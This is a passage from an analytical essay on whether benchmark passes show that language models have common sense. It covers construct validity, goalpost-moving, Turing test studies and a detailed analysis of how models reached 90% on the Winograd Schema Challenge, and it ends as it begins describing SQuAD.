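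A further weakness of explanations is that a system could learn to produce good ones, as it could any other text. Block's machine could store them along with its answers. Failures are easier to interpret. Kocijan and colleagues report that models which chose the right answer often couldn't pick out the right reason for it, which is a fair sign that something was missing. Asking for explanations makes a test harder to pass by accident, but doesn't directly show how a system reached its answer.

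### Using many tests to check one

Another approach keeps the short tests and looks at how their results fit together. Freiesleben takes it from Cronbach and Meehl, who held that a hidden trait gets its meaning from its place in a *nomological network*, a set of expected relations between that trait, other traits and things we can observe. For reasoning, his procedure goes like this:

1. Write down which simple tasks make up reasoning, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism, and how reasoning should relate to other abilities. In people, it goes with working memory, and Freiesleben's example treats it as unrelated to emotional intelligence.
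2. Build a benchmark for each simple task. Check that its items represent the task, that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task, and that it predicts success in actual use.
3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score and compare it across many models with their scores for other abilities. It should rise and fall with working memory (*convergent* evidence) and show little relation to emotional intelligence (*discriminant* evidence).
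4. If the results don't match, revise either the benchmarks or the network.

Some studies suggest that language models have high reasoning scores but poor working memory. The reasoning benchmarks may be bad, or reasoning in machines may not depend on working memory as it does in people. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. That is sensible while benchmarks are as poor as Bean and colleagues found them, but it risks treating a difference between models and people as a defect in the test. Applied too strictly, this approach would bring back the assumption that a machine must think as people do.

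Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, works from the scores toward the abilities. The starting point is a standard equation from psychology:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of a model's scores on all the tests, *f* is a shorter list of its hidden abilities, *L* is a table of how much each test depends on each ability, and *e* is error specific to each test, such as error caused by confusing instructions. A computer finds the values that best fit the scores of many models. If two tests are supposed to measure the same ability, *L* should show that both depend heavily on it and that unrelated tests depend on it less.

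Kearns applied this to 4,395 models and 19 short tests, which ranged from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.64. A single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the hidden abilities explained. Ilić and Gignac had found a similar factor in 2024 and called it "artificial general ability". Kearns thinks the factor mostly reflects model size, since bigger models do better at nearly everything.

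To correct for this, Kearns made the abilities depend on the logarithm of a model's size. He also replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, which starts at the rate for guessing and levels off near a perfect score. Three factors then replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. One was strongest on tests of sarcasm, humor and everyday causes, which are roughly the tests one would expect to require common sense.

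But when Kearns used the curve and left out size, he got almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). So the curve apparently broke up the general factor, which weakens the case that this factor reflected size rather than ability. Even a close link with size wouldn't show that the ability was unreal. In a school with pupils of all ages, a general factor would follow age closely, because older children have learned more. Kearns's method also predicted results on unseen tests better than an existing method in 12 of 19 cases, but the average improvement was too small to rule out chance.

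These methods can therefore show that a test correlates with the wrong things, for instance that a "common sense" score goes up and down with spelling rather than with other tests of common sense. But when several tests agree, the methods can't show that they all measure the ability they are named for, because the same shortcut might work on all of them.

### What the view predicts

If the models passed by relying on something narrower, changing a test should lower their scores much more than people's. Which changes lower a model's score should depend on what it relied on. Removing telltale word pairs should lower the score of a model that used them. A model that had memorized the published sentences should do worse on new ones of equal difficulty, and one whose knowledge was tied to pronouns should do worse when a question about containers takes some other form.

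Early evidence of this pattern comes from a 2021 study by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who changed how models were trained for and scored on Winograd-style tests to remove several sources of undeserved credit. Kocijan and colleagues report that the scores of existing models dropped significantly. They add that the systems in the study had all been trained on labeled examples, so the result may not apply to models that learned only from raw text.

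If the view is right, training a model on one alteration also shouldn't help it much with another. A model that kept its score on new alterations of every kind, and could use the same knowledge to plan how to load a van, would be a counterexample, even if the view was right about the systems of 2019.

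## The view that critics changed the standard after each success

Verdicts like Davis and Morgenstern's were familiar to anyone who had followed AI for long. A machine does what people had said it couldn't, and they then decide that the task never required intelligence. Researchers call this pattern the *AI effect*, or *goalpost-moving* when they mean it as an accusation. Goalpost-moving is changing what counts as having an ability after a system has met the earlier standard.

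### An old complaint

Pamela McCorduck described the pattern in *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field, first published in 1979. She wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple informal problem, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Hofstadter gave the complaint its best-known wording in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, published the same year, which says that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. He called this Tesler's theorem, after the computer scientist Larry Tesler.

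Tesler writes in *CV*, his online résumé, that what he actually said, around 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The popular version, which has "AI" in place of "intelligence", could just describe a harmless change of label, since people tend to stop calling software "AI" once it works well. Tesler was talking about intelligence itself. He thought that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so for them whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

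Alan Turing had noticed a version of this by 1948. He wrote that two people could disagree about whether the same machine was intelligent because one of them had found out the rules of its behavior. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) presents this as one reason Turing later wanted ordinary people, not experts on machines, to be the judges in his test.

The most serious form of the complaint is that no result could count against the critics' claim. If a critic says that machines lack intelligence and, after each success, picks a new standard from the things machines still can't do, the claim will come out true however capable machines become. It therefore carries no information about machines. Krašovec (2025) argues in *The AI effect today* that much current criticism has this form. He adds that nobody says a task doesn't need real intelligence until AI has done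 it.

The history of chess as a test shows that critics did not always change the standard after a machine met it. According to Gonçalves, Turing was at first content to use chess as a testbed for machine intelligence. In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi pressed him to consider language instead. His critics dismissed chess because it follows fixed rules, at a time when no machine played it well. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* says that when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, chess "suddenly became less important in the intelligence discussion". But some critics had never thought it important. Critics as a group can seem to change their minds when different people are speaking, so the charge of moving the goalposts applies only to a person who had accepted the earlier standard.

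In 1979 Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov, he said that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. Whether he changed the standard or just learned something depends on his reasons for changing his mind.

The accusation is also about the critics, not directly about the models. A critic who changes the standard out of wounded pride may still be right that the machine lacks common sense. If critics do behave this way, we should trust their word less and examine their arguments more closely. But the unstated premise that only a system with the ability could pass the test is still just as doubtful.

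### Do people shift their standards?

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the best-known experiments on this, by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin. They listed ten human attributes they took AI to share, such as using language, using logic and remembering things, and ten they took to be distinctively human, such as having a sense of humor, holding beliefs and being moral. They then asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. Respondents rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

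In the main test, about 400 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and about 400 read one about trees. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Further experiments addressed other explanations, such as participants guessing what the researchers wanted. In one of them, just mentioning advances in AI produced the effect. The five studies involved 5,111 people in all.

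This looks like goalpost-moving, and Santoro and Monin set out to study it under that name. They had also expected people to downgrade the attributes humans share with AI, but readers of the AI article considered logic and language just as essential to being human as before. McCorduck's critics, by contrast, declared that a skill wasn't thinking when a machine had just acquired it.

The experiments were also about what makes someone human, which is a different question from what makes something intelligent. The participants had not set a standard for machines that they could later abandon. In their summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin note that participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. They wonder whether people who now use such programs every day would react the same way.

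A newer study, *Moving the Goal Posts*, found a similar shift in judgments of art. After ChatGPT's release, people in Reddit art forums and critics on the website Artnet gave more importance to criteria that don't apply to AI. The release is only a rough marker, because programs that make pictures from a description had become popular earlier that year. The study also included an experiment, which is better evidence. Participants who had first evaluated a sculpture made by AI gave more weight to such criteria when they then rated a sculpture made by a person.

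People don't always react to capable machines by stressing what makes humans different, though. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports experiments in which machines' social and emotional skills led participants to credit them with something like a human mind, and then to regard people as less human. When the machines had abilities that no human has, participants instead contrasted people with them.

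These studies provide fair evidence that news about AI changes what people emphasize. None of them followed researchers who had named a test in advance and then watched a machine pass it, so a real case is more useful for seeing how such researchers respond.

### The Turing test

Turing proposed his test in 1950. In the form most people know, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and decides which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes. Later organizers often treated this forecast as a pass mark, though he didn't offer it as one.

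Gonçalves argues that Turing meant his test as a thought experiment about what digital computers could do. Turing also required that the machine learn to converse rather than be built to pass. In a 1951 talk, he said that arranging a machine's education so that it ended up with a structure fixed in advance would be "a gross form of cheating".

Other people ran the test anyway. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA as a striking form of Turing's test. ELIZA was a simple program that followed a script to imitate a psychotherapist. Many users responded to it as if it understood them, a tendency researchers still call the *ELIZA effect*. From the early 1990s the entrepreneur Hugh Loebner paid for an annual contest between chatbots, and a program called PC Therapist won the first three. In 1995 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, asked Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize". That same year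 Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford gave a talk called "The Turing Test Considered Harmful".

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test with the 73% result that supporters of Chen and colleagues cite. Each judge held two typed conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a program, and then said which was the person. A program that judges couldn't tell from a human would be picked as the person about half the time. The judges were undergraduates and paid online volunteers. Particle News' *Study finds GPT-4.5 can be mistaken for a human* gives the number of these games as 1,023. For some of them, Jones and Bergen instructed the model to play a particular kind of person.

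| Program | Instructed to play a person | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with these instructions clearly passed, since judges picked it as the human far more often than they picked the real person. They picked Llama close to half the time, too close to distinguish it from the humans.

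In the lower rows, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a 1960s program that can do almost nothing except hold a simple conversation. GPT-4.5 doubled its score when Jones and Bergen gave it instructions on how to behave, although its knowledge of language was the same either way. Harding and Sharadin could reply that a model without the instructions isn't trying to seem human, so its low score doesn't show that it can't. That seems right, but it also means that the score depends heavily on manner, and that a program can lose by being too polite and too well informed.

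Jones and Bergen's paper appeared in *PNAS* in May 2026 and included a version of the test with 15-minute conversations. Particle News reports that judges in that version picked the newer GPT-5 as the human 59.3% of the time, only slightly above chance. The longer conversations may have helped the judges, but the model was also different, so the comparison doesn't show how much.

Supporters and skeptics disagreed more about the importance of the numbers than about the numbers themselves. Gonçalves considers the result a scientific discovery because it showed that a machine can master language by learning from patterns of use, without human-written rules. He asks who, before that, would have said that learning and using a language takes no intelligence. According to an article in Scientific American, the pass "barely made the news", though people in the 1990s would probably have been astonished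 by systems that could talk fluently about science.

Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, granted that the new systems were better than earlier ones but thought the result less impressive than it seemed. He wrote that a program that fools many people some of the time might not fool a trained judge. The philosopher Peter Millican said in Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* that ELIZA had somewhat undermined the test by showing that people are much easier to deceive than anyone had thought.

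Jones was fairly cautious about the result. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, he stressed what it means for trust between strangers online. In Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, he said that a major criticism of the test concerns its behaviorism, the idea that "to be intelligent is to display intelligent behavior", and that one might want to add other conditions.

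### When a critic may change the test

A critic of AI may look for a better test after a system passes one, provided that she keeps the same definition of the ability and can show that something without the ability can pass the original test. Doctors would likewise look for a better blood test, without redefining the infection, if the one they used also came back positive in uninfected people.

*Summits and Goalposts*, a blog post by gus1365199, makes a similar point by comparing the situation to a false summit. A climber who reaches what looked like the top may see higher ground beyond it, even though the mountain hasn't changed. Similarly, people may have honestly thought that fluent conversation would be enough for understanding, and realized that they had wanted something more only when they encountered a fluent machine.

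The critic needs independent evidence that the machine lacks the ability, such as failure at other tasks that call for it. It would be circular to argue that the test must be bad because a machine passed it and machines can't think. Knowing how the machine works isn't enough either, because brains work somehow too, and Turing's remark of 1948 was about people who deny that something is intelligent once they know how it works. Independent evidence was easy to get for Deep Blue, which could only play chess, so Hofstadter had good reason to conclude that chess doesn't require general intelligence. It was also easy to get for ELIZA, but it is much harder to get for a language model that can do many other things.

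Three questions help to separate a repaired test from a moved goalpost:

1. Did anyone name the flaw before a machine passed?
2. Does the new test measure the same ability as the old one?
3. Did the critic say what result would count next time?

A warning given before a machine passes a test can't be a reaction to its success, so it matters whether critics objected in advance. Some critics of the Turing test did. Hayes, Ford and Minsky objected to practical versions of it thirty years before GPT-4.5, and Levesque offered his pronoun problems as an alternative more than a decade before that model. A later objection can still be sound, since some flaws come to light only when people study how a system passed. Davis and Morgenstern changed their minds about the Winograd schemas after systems had passed them, though others had warned them early on.

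Critics differ on whether they are still testing for the same thing. Marcus's trained judges would make the test harder, as would longer conversations, but it would still test whether a machine can converse as well as a person. Krašovec found a different argument in recent writing about AlphaGo, that a program isn't intelligent because it has no feelings. If critics who say this had previously accepted skill at Go as a sign of intelligence, they now require something different. Block held in 1981 that intelligence depends on the process behind the behavior, so anyone who shared his view from the start can repeat it now without changing their standard.

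In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, and their rules gave each judge two hours with each candidate. Kapor could lose that bet, so the charge of untestability does not apply to his position. Russell set no pass mark for the gaps he identified, so nobody could hold him to such a bet or accuse him of moving the mark.

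Agreeing on a definition in advance may not settle whether a system meets it. Years before ChatGPT, OpenAI's charter defined artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Yet when OpenAI and Microsoft revised their contract in October 2025, they arranged for a panel of experts to verify any announcement that OpenAI had achieved it. Someone still has to decide which work counts, how to measure it and which humans to compare the system with.

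### The same questions for supporters

Supporters can also change the standard by lowering it. They are rarely accused of this, perhaps because a dropped condition is harder to notice than an added one.

Gonçalves relies on Turing's ban on coaching to exclude ELIZA and the Loebner chatbots, which their programmers built to seem human. He then accepts that language models have passed. But GPT-4.5 passed only when Jones and Bergen told it what sort of person to play, and judges usually identified it as the machine without those instructions. Anyone who enforces the ban against ELIZA should explain why the instructions don't break it. They could argue that a few lines of instruction are very different from building a machine to seem human, since the model had learned its language from ordinary text.

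Another way to lower a standard is to compare the machine with the wrong number. In an earlier experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), each judge talked for five minutes to a single partner, either a person or a program. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% of the time, and actual humans 67% of the time, significantly more often than GPT-4. Guessing would give 50%, but judges should take a program for human as often as they do real people if they can't tell the difference. GPT-4 fell short of that standard, although the title suggests that it matched people. The later experiment was better partly because judges had to choose directly between a person and a program.

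The 2014 announcement that Marcus recalled had both faults. The organizers of an event in London declared that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test after it convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. They had turned Turing's forecast into a pass mark of 30%. The chatbot was also presented as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine writing in a foreign language, so judges were inclined to excuse its mistakes. A critic who refused to count this as a pass wasn't changing the standard.

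Supporters had a similar choice with the Winograd schemas, because the best score of 2019 was between the two published human baselines. Anyone who claims that machines have matched people on this test should say which baseline they are using, and ideally should have chosen it before seeing the machine's score.

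## How the Winograd Schema Challenge was passed

In November 2019, a program correctly identified what the pronoun referred to in 90.1% of the 273 standard Winograd sentences. Three years earlier, the best entry in a public competition on similar problems had scored 58%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Nobody had given the new program a list of facts about the trophies and suitcases in the sentences, and some researchers suspected that it had found a shortcut. Researchers can check this because nearly every sentence is paired with an almost identical one that has the opposite answer.

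### Why the sentences come in pairs

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) sets out the rules for writing a schema. The sentence must mention two people, things or groups, followed by a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either. It must also contain a *special word* that, when replaced with an *alternate word*, changes which of the two the pronoun refers to. In "Paul tried to call George on the phone, but he wasn't available", "he" is George. If "successful" replaces "available", "he" is Paul.

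Because of this pairing, any rule that doesn't use the special word gives the same answer to both versions of a sentence. That answer is right for exactly one version, so the rule scores 50%.

The pairing does not stop a program from using the special word and ignoring most of the rest of the sentence. Levesque and his co-authors rejected a sentence in which women stop taking pills because "they" are either pregnant or carcinogenic. Only the women can be pregnant and only the pills can be carcinogenic, so a program could answer both versions without knowing who stopped taking what. The writers of schemas had to spot such sentences themselves. Levesque and his co-authors advised them to use randomly chosen people's names, because "George" is no more associated with being available than "Paul" is. They called a schema *Google-proof* if no obvious statistical test on a large body of text would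 reliably give the answer.

Schemas also had to be easy for people, which ruled out many promising ideas. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he had won the competition", the winner is clearly Bill. But changing "jealous" to "pleased" doesn't make Frank the obvious winner, since Frank might be pleased for Bill. Davis managed to write about three schemas an hour.

Levesque and colleagues claimed that a program answering a series of these questions correctly would be doing something we would say shows thinking in people. They preferred this to the stronger claim that it would very probably be "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". They expected such a program to need a large store of explicit knowledge about space, time, emotions and so on, but if statistical methods worked better, they wrote, "so be it". But they thought a system using statistics alone, without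 knowledge of the world or anything like reasoning, would violate the spirit of the test. They didn't say how to tell whether a statistical system had picked up such knowledge from text, and that became the main question once language models began to do well.

### From 58% to 90%

The speech-software company Nuance Communications sponsored a competition with cash prizes. In *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz describe a plan for two rounds of at least 60 questions each, with a pass mark of 90%. Schemas took so long to write that the first round used ordinary pronoun problems instead, many of them from books. In one, adapted from *Little Women*, the program must decide whether Mrs. March or the baby's mother dressed the baby "as tenderly as if it had been her own". Unlike schemas, these problems don't come in pairs with opposite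 answers, so a rule such as choosing the subject of the sentence might help a program.

Six programs attempted 60 of these problems in 2016. According to the organizers' web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the best score was 58%, or 35 right answers, by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China. Nobody won a prize, and the second round, with real schemas, never took place. Someone guessing at random between two options would get at least 35 right about one time in eight, and it is more likely than not that at least one of six such guessers would do so. Some of the problems may have had more than two options, which would make the score slightly more impressive. On the real Winograd sentences, Liu's system scored 52.8%.

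Language models then improved quickly. The scores below, which Kocijan and colleagues collected, are all for the 273 standard sentences.

| Date | System | Trained on similar sentences? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A group of 14 small language models | No | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | No | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT | Yes | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa | Yes | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | No | 88.3% |

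RoBERTa is a version of BERT trained for longer on more text. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had fine-tuned it on the sentences in WinoGrande. RoBERTa's 246 correct answers were just enough to reach the competition's 90% mark, although the competition would have used unpublished sentences. GPT-3's score was *zero-shot*, meaning that the model was not trained on the task and saw no worked examples.

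### How a language model picks an answer

A model like GPT-2 only estimates how probable a piece of text is, so researchers had to turn each schema into a question about probability. They wrote the sentence out twice, with each candidate in place of the pronoun, and took the more probable version as the model's answer. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, explain that the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

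*P*(*w*₁ … *w*ₙ) = *P*(*w*₁) × *P*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × *P*(*w*ₙ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁)

For the trophy sentence, let *c* be everything up to and including "because", and let *r* be the ending, "is too large". The two versions share *c*, so the model picks the trophy if

*P*(the trophy | *c*) × *P*(*r* | *c*, the trophy) > *P*(the suitcase | *c*) × *P*(*r* | *c*, the suitcase)

The first factor on each side reflects only how likely the noun is to follow "because". It is the same whether the later word is "large" or "small", so it favors the same noun both times. If this preference is strong enough, the model will get one twin right and the other wrong. Some researchers therefore left this factor out and compared only the endings. For the largest GPT-2 model that Trichelair and colleagues tested, this raised the score from 64.5% to 69.2%.

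This procedure is statistical, but counting how often "trophy" and "large" appear together wouldn't be enough. A model can get both twins right only if the probability it gives to "large" or "small" depends on which noun came just before. In the trophy sentence, it has to rate "too large" as more likely after the object that goes inside, and "too small" as more likely after the container.

BERT and RoBERTa learn by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. The fine-tuned versions score the sentence with each candidate filled in, and training adjusts the model until the correct candidate usually scores higher.

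### Copies in the training text

Levesque and colleagues said that their schemas would be Google-proof as long as nobody posted the answers online. But they printed the answers beside the examples in their paper, and Davis put the whole collection on the web. Language models are trained on web pages, so their training data probably included some of the schemas and answers.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports a search for test items in the model's training text. The search flagged 45% of the Winograd sentences as possible overlaps. GPT-3 scored 2.6% lower on the remaining sentences, and OpenAI marked the Winograd result with an asterisk. The drop is small, but the search relied on matching runs of words and could have missed a paraphrase.

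The Winograd sentences in SuperGLUE provide a further check, because nobody had published their test portion before. Given some worked examples, GPT-3 scored 80.1% on these and 88.6% on the standard sentences. Some of the gap may come from contamination, but the two sets also differ in other ways, and not all of the SuperGLUE sentences come in pairs. The best fine-tuned system at the time scored 93.8% on the SuperGLUE sentences, so systems could do very well without having seen the test items.

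In *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) looked for sentences similar to the schemas as well as copies of them. They took the two main phrases of each schema, such as "couldn't lift" and "was so heavy", and searched the training text of BERT and RoBERTa for sentences with both phrases in that order, within ten words of each other.

| Model | Score where they found a match | Score where they found none |
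|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.2% of 53 sentences | 69.5% of 220 sentences |
| RoBERTa | 91.7% of 252 sentences | 85.7% of 21 sentences |

Both models did better on the matched sentences. For RoBERTa, however, the difference was about one answer. It got 18 of the 21 unmatched sentences right and would have needed 19 to do as well as it did on the matched ones. Emami and colleagues add that the matched sentences may have been easier for some reason unrelated to the match.

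Exact copies helped the models less than one might expect. A copy of "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy" doesn't show who was heavy, but a sentence in which Tom could not lift Melissa because "she" was so heavy does, since "she" has to be Melissa. RoBERTa did slightly worse on the sentences with the closest matches than on the rest, and Emami and colleagues conclude that the models relied more on similar sentences than on memorized copies. This doesn't obviously count against the models, because a reader who had never lifted anything would also have to learn from sentences like the one about Melissa.

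### Answers that word association gave away

Trichelair and colleagues found that ordinary word association favors the right answer in 37 of the 273 sentences, or about 13.5%. One example is "I'm sure that my map will show this building; it is very famous", because people call buildings famous much more often than maps.

The early language models did far better on these 37 sentences than on the other 236. The largest GPT-2 model got 91.9% of the 37 right but only 65.7% of the rest. Still, 37 sentences are too few to account for a very high score. A program that got all of them right and guessed on the others would average about 155 correct answers out of 273, or 57%.

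Trichelair and colleagues also tested whether models were reacting to the candidates' names. In one schema, Emma did not pass the ball to Janie although "she" saw that Janie was open, so "she" is Emma. If the names are swapped, "she" should be Janie. This swap worked in 131 sentences. The accuracy of the group of 14 small models fell from 63.4% to 53.4% on the swapped versions, and the group changed its answer in only 44% of the sentences, when it should have changed it in all of them. The largest GPT-2 model's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 61.8%, and it changed its answer in 63%.

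Much of what these early models had gained over guessing was therefore spurious. But none of them had scored above 70%, and the later models could have been different. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) retrained the RoBERTa system in *Back to Square One*, and it scored 89.71% on the Winograd sentences. It scored 89.45% without the 37 that Trichelair and colleagues had identified, so those sentences did not explain its high score.

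### Scoring the twins together

Elazar and colleagues thought that the usual way of scoring was too generous, because it gave a program credit for one twin even if it got the other wrong. They proposed to give each group of near-identical sentences the score of its worst member:

groupScore(*x*ᵢ) = minⱼ *f*(*x*ᵢⱼ)

Here *x*ᵢ is a group of sentences, *x*ᵢⱼ is one sentence in it, and *f* is the ordinary score for that sentence. For Winograd twins, *f* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a pair scores a point only if both answers are right. Under this *paired scoring*, random guessing gets 25% of pairs right, and a program that ignores the special word gets none.

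Under paired scoring, RoBERTa's result fell from 89.71% to 79.41%. Elazar and colleagues dropped one sentence in the collection, which belongs to a set of three, leaving 272 sentences in 136 pairs. RoBERTa got 244 sentences right and 28 wrong, and it got 108 pairs right and failed 28. Each failed pair must therefore contain exactly one error.

The same calculation works for any pair of scores. Let *s* be the ordinary score, *p* the paired score and *b* the share of pairs with both answers wrong. The share with exactly one right answer is then 1 − *p* − *b*. Counting right answers per pair gives 2*s* = 2*p* + (1 − *p* − *b*), so

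*b* = 1 + *p* − 2*s*

For RoBERTa, *b* is zero. In each of the 28 failed pairs, the model picked the same referent both times, as if "it" meant the trophy whether "it" was too large or too small. Ordinary scoring gave the model 28 points for those pairs, one for each correct answer. If it had guessed at random on the pairs it couldn't solve, it should have got both answers wrong in about a quarter of them.

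The ten-point drop isn't by itself evidence of a shortcut, because paired scoring is stricter. If a program got 89.71% of sentences right and its errors fell at random, it would get about 80% of pairs right, almost exactly what RoBERTa got. A person who scored 92% on single sentences would likewise drop to about 85%. It is more telling that RoBERTa changed its answer in 108 pairs and was right every time, which no rule that ignores the special word could do.

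### Sentences with parts missing

A model could still use a rule that relies on the special word and ignores most of the rest of the sentence, like the one that would solve the sentence about the pills. To test for such rules, Elazar and colleagues removed parts of the sentences. In one version they deleted the two candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In the other they kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. They reasoned that if it did better than chance, it must be using something other than understanding.

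They did this with two fine-tuning methods. The usual one adds a new component to the model for choosing between the candidates, while the alternative uses the component the model already has for predicting words. The table shows paired scores on the original Winograd sentences. Random guessing would score 25%.

| What the model saw | Usual method | Alternative method |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 79.4% | 80.9% |
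| The sentence without the candidates | 40.4% | 29.8% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 33.9% | 22.3% |

Elazar and colleagues conclude from the results for the usual method that the Winograd collection contains many artifacts. It probably has a fair number, including some that Trichelair and colleagues missed. But even if all of RoBERTa's successes on the damaged sentences came from shortcuts that it also used on the intact ones, shortcuts would explain only about half of the pairs it solved.

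The results from the alternative method are harder to reconcile with their conclusion. With this method, the model scored slightly better on whole sentences, even though its paired scores on damaged ones were close to chance. It still got around 60% of single damaged sentences right, so it made some use of such cues. The test contained shortcuts, but a model apparently didn't need to rely on them heavily to do this well.

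Success on a damaged sentence also may not always mean a shortcut. Elazar and colleagues expected people to be unable to solve these sentences properly, but they don't report testing this. Someone who reads "doesn't fit into because it is too large" and has to choose between a trophy and a suitcase can make a good guess with a little common sense, because suitcases are for putting things in. RoBERTa solved both damaged versions of the trophy pair, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that it may have memorized this famous example. They found the sentence on several websites, two of which were in a web archive of the kind used to train RoBERTa.

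### What the models knew before fine-tuning

Another worry was that fine-tuning could teach a model the facts it was being tested on. One Winograd sentence describes a large ball that crashed through a table because "it" was made of steel. In a WinoGrande training sentence, a steel property is harder than a wooden one. A model could learn the fact it needs for the first sentence from the second, without learning anything about styrofoam, which replaces steel in the other version of the Winograd sentence. Elazar and colleagues argue that common sense involves far too many facts for any such training set to teach, so a good test should measure what a model had learned before fine-tuning.

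The researchers therefore tested six models without fine-tuning. To do this, they replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and hid the special word. For example, a model read "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because the trophy is too ___" and had to choose between "large" and "small".

Only some of the results support the claim in their abstract that popular language models "perform randomly" in this setting. On the original Winograd sentences, the four smaller or older models got between 13% and 27% of pairs right, which is no better than chance. The larger version of RoBERTa got 47.8%, and the best-scoring model, a relative of BERT called ALBERT-xxlarge, got 57.6%. Leaving out the 37 sentences with known associations lowered these scores only to 42.5% and 54.8%. On WinoGrande, no model got more than 21% of pairs right. Elazar and colleagues give the WinoGrande results more weight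 because they had found fewer artifacts in that dataset.

Even the WinoGrande results aren't random. ALBERT-xxlarge got 58.68% of single sentences and 20.83% of pairs right. If both figures cover the same sentences, the formula above implies that it got both answers wrong in about 3.5% of pairs. Random guessing would get both right and both wrong equally often, in 25% of pairs each. In most pairs ALBERT-xxlarge chose the same word twice, probably because it rated that word more likely in general, but when its choice changed, it got both answers right six times as often as it got both wrong. It had some of the relevant knowledge, but usually too little to overcome its preference for one of the words.

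Elazar and colleagues also measured how quickly fine-tuning helped. Without fine-tuning, the largest ALBERT model got 17% of the WinoGrande pairs right. After 2,000 training sentences it got 53%, and after 16,000 it got 64%. They read the slow later gains as a sign that the models were picking up common sense piece by piece from the training set. But the early jump could well have come from learning what the task is, since 2,000 sentences can't teach a model much about the world. Elazar and colleagues allow that this may be true of ALBERT. RoBERTa fits their reading better, because it was still below chance after 4,000 sentences and reached 52% only after 10,000.

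### The case of GPT-3

The models in these experiments all date from 2018 to 2020 and learned by filling in hidden words. Elazar and colleagues didn't run their tests on GPT-3, but they called its results "rather impressive" and consistent with their view of how to test common sense, since the model had seen at most a few dozen worked examples. They also warned that GPT-3's training text included some of the Winograd questions.

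GPT-3's ordinary score doesn't give its exact paired score, but it does set a minimum. A score of 88.3% means 32 wrong answers. Even if each of them was in a different pair, GPT-3 got both twins right in at least 104 of the 136 pairs, or 76%. It did this without any fine-tuning, so the worry about the steel ball doesn't apply. Contamination may have helped. Cues in the special words may have helped too, and nobody can rule that out without also testing GPT-3 on the damaged sentences. But the 37 sentences with known associations are too few to explain 104 solved pairs, and a program that ignored the special word would have solved none.

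## How the reading-comprehension and inference tests were passed

Winograd schemas were slow to write, so the collection stayed small. The tests of reading and inference that became popular a few years later were far larger, because researchers hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to write the questions. Developers could then train a model on tens of thousands of questions like those in the test. But any habits the crowdworkers had when writing questions appeared in both the training questions and the test.

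### SQuAD

Rajpurkar, Zhang and two colleagues at Stanford published the best-known reading test, *SQuAD*, in 2016. They picked 536 articles at random from the 10,000 most prominent on English Wikipedia. Crowdworkers spent about four minutes on each paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it, and highlighted the shortest piece of text that answered each one. The researchers told them to use their own words and blocked copying and pasting on the website. The workers wrote 107,785 questions in total. For example, one paragraph mentions water vapor that "falls under gravity", and a worker asked what causes precipitation to fall, with "gravity" as the answer.

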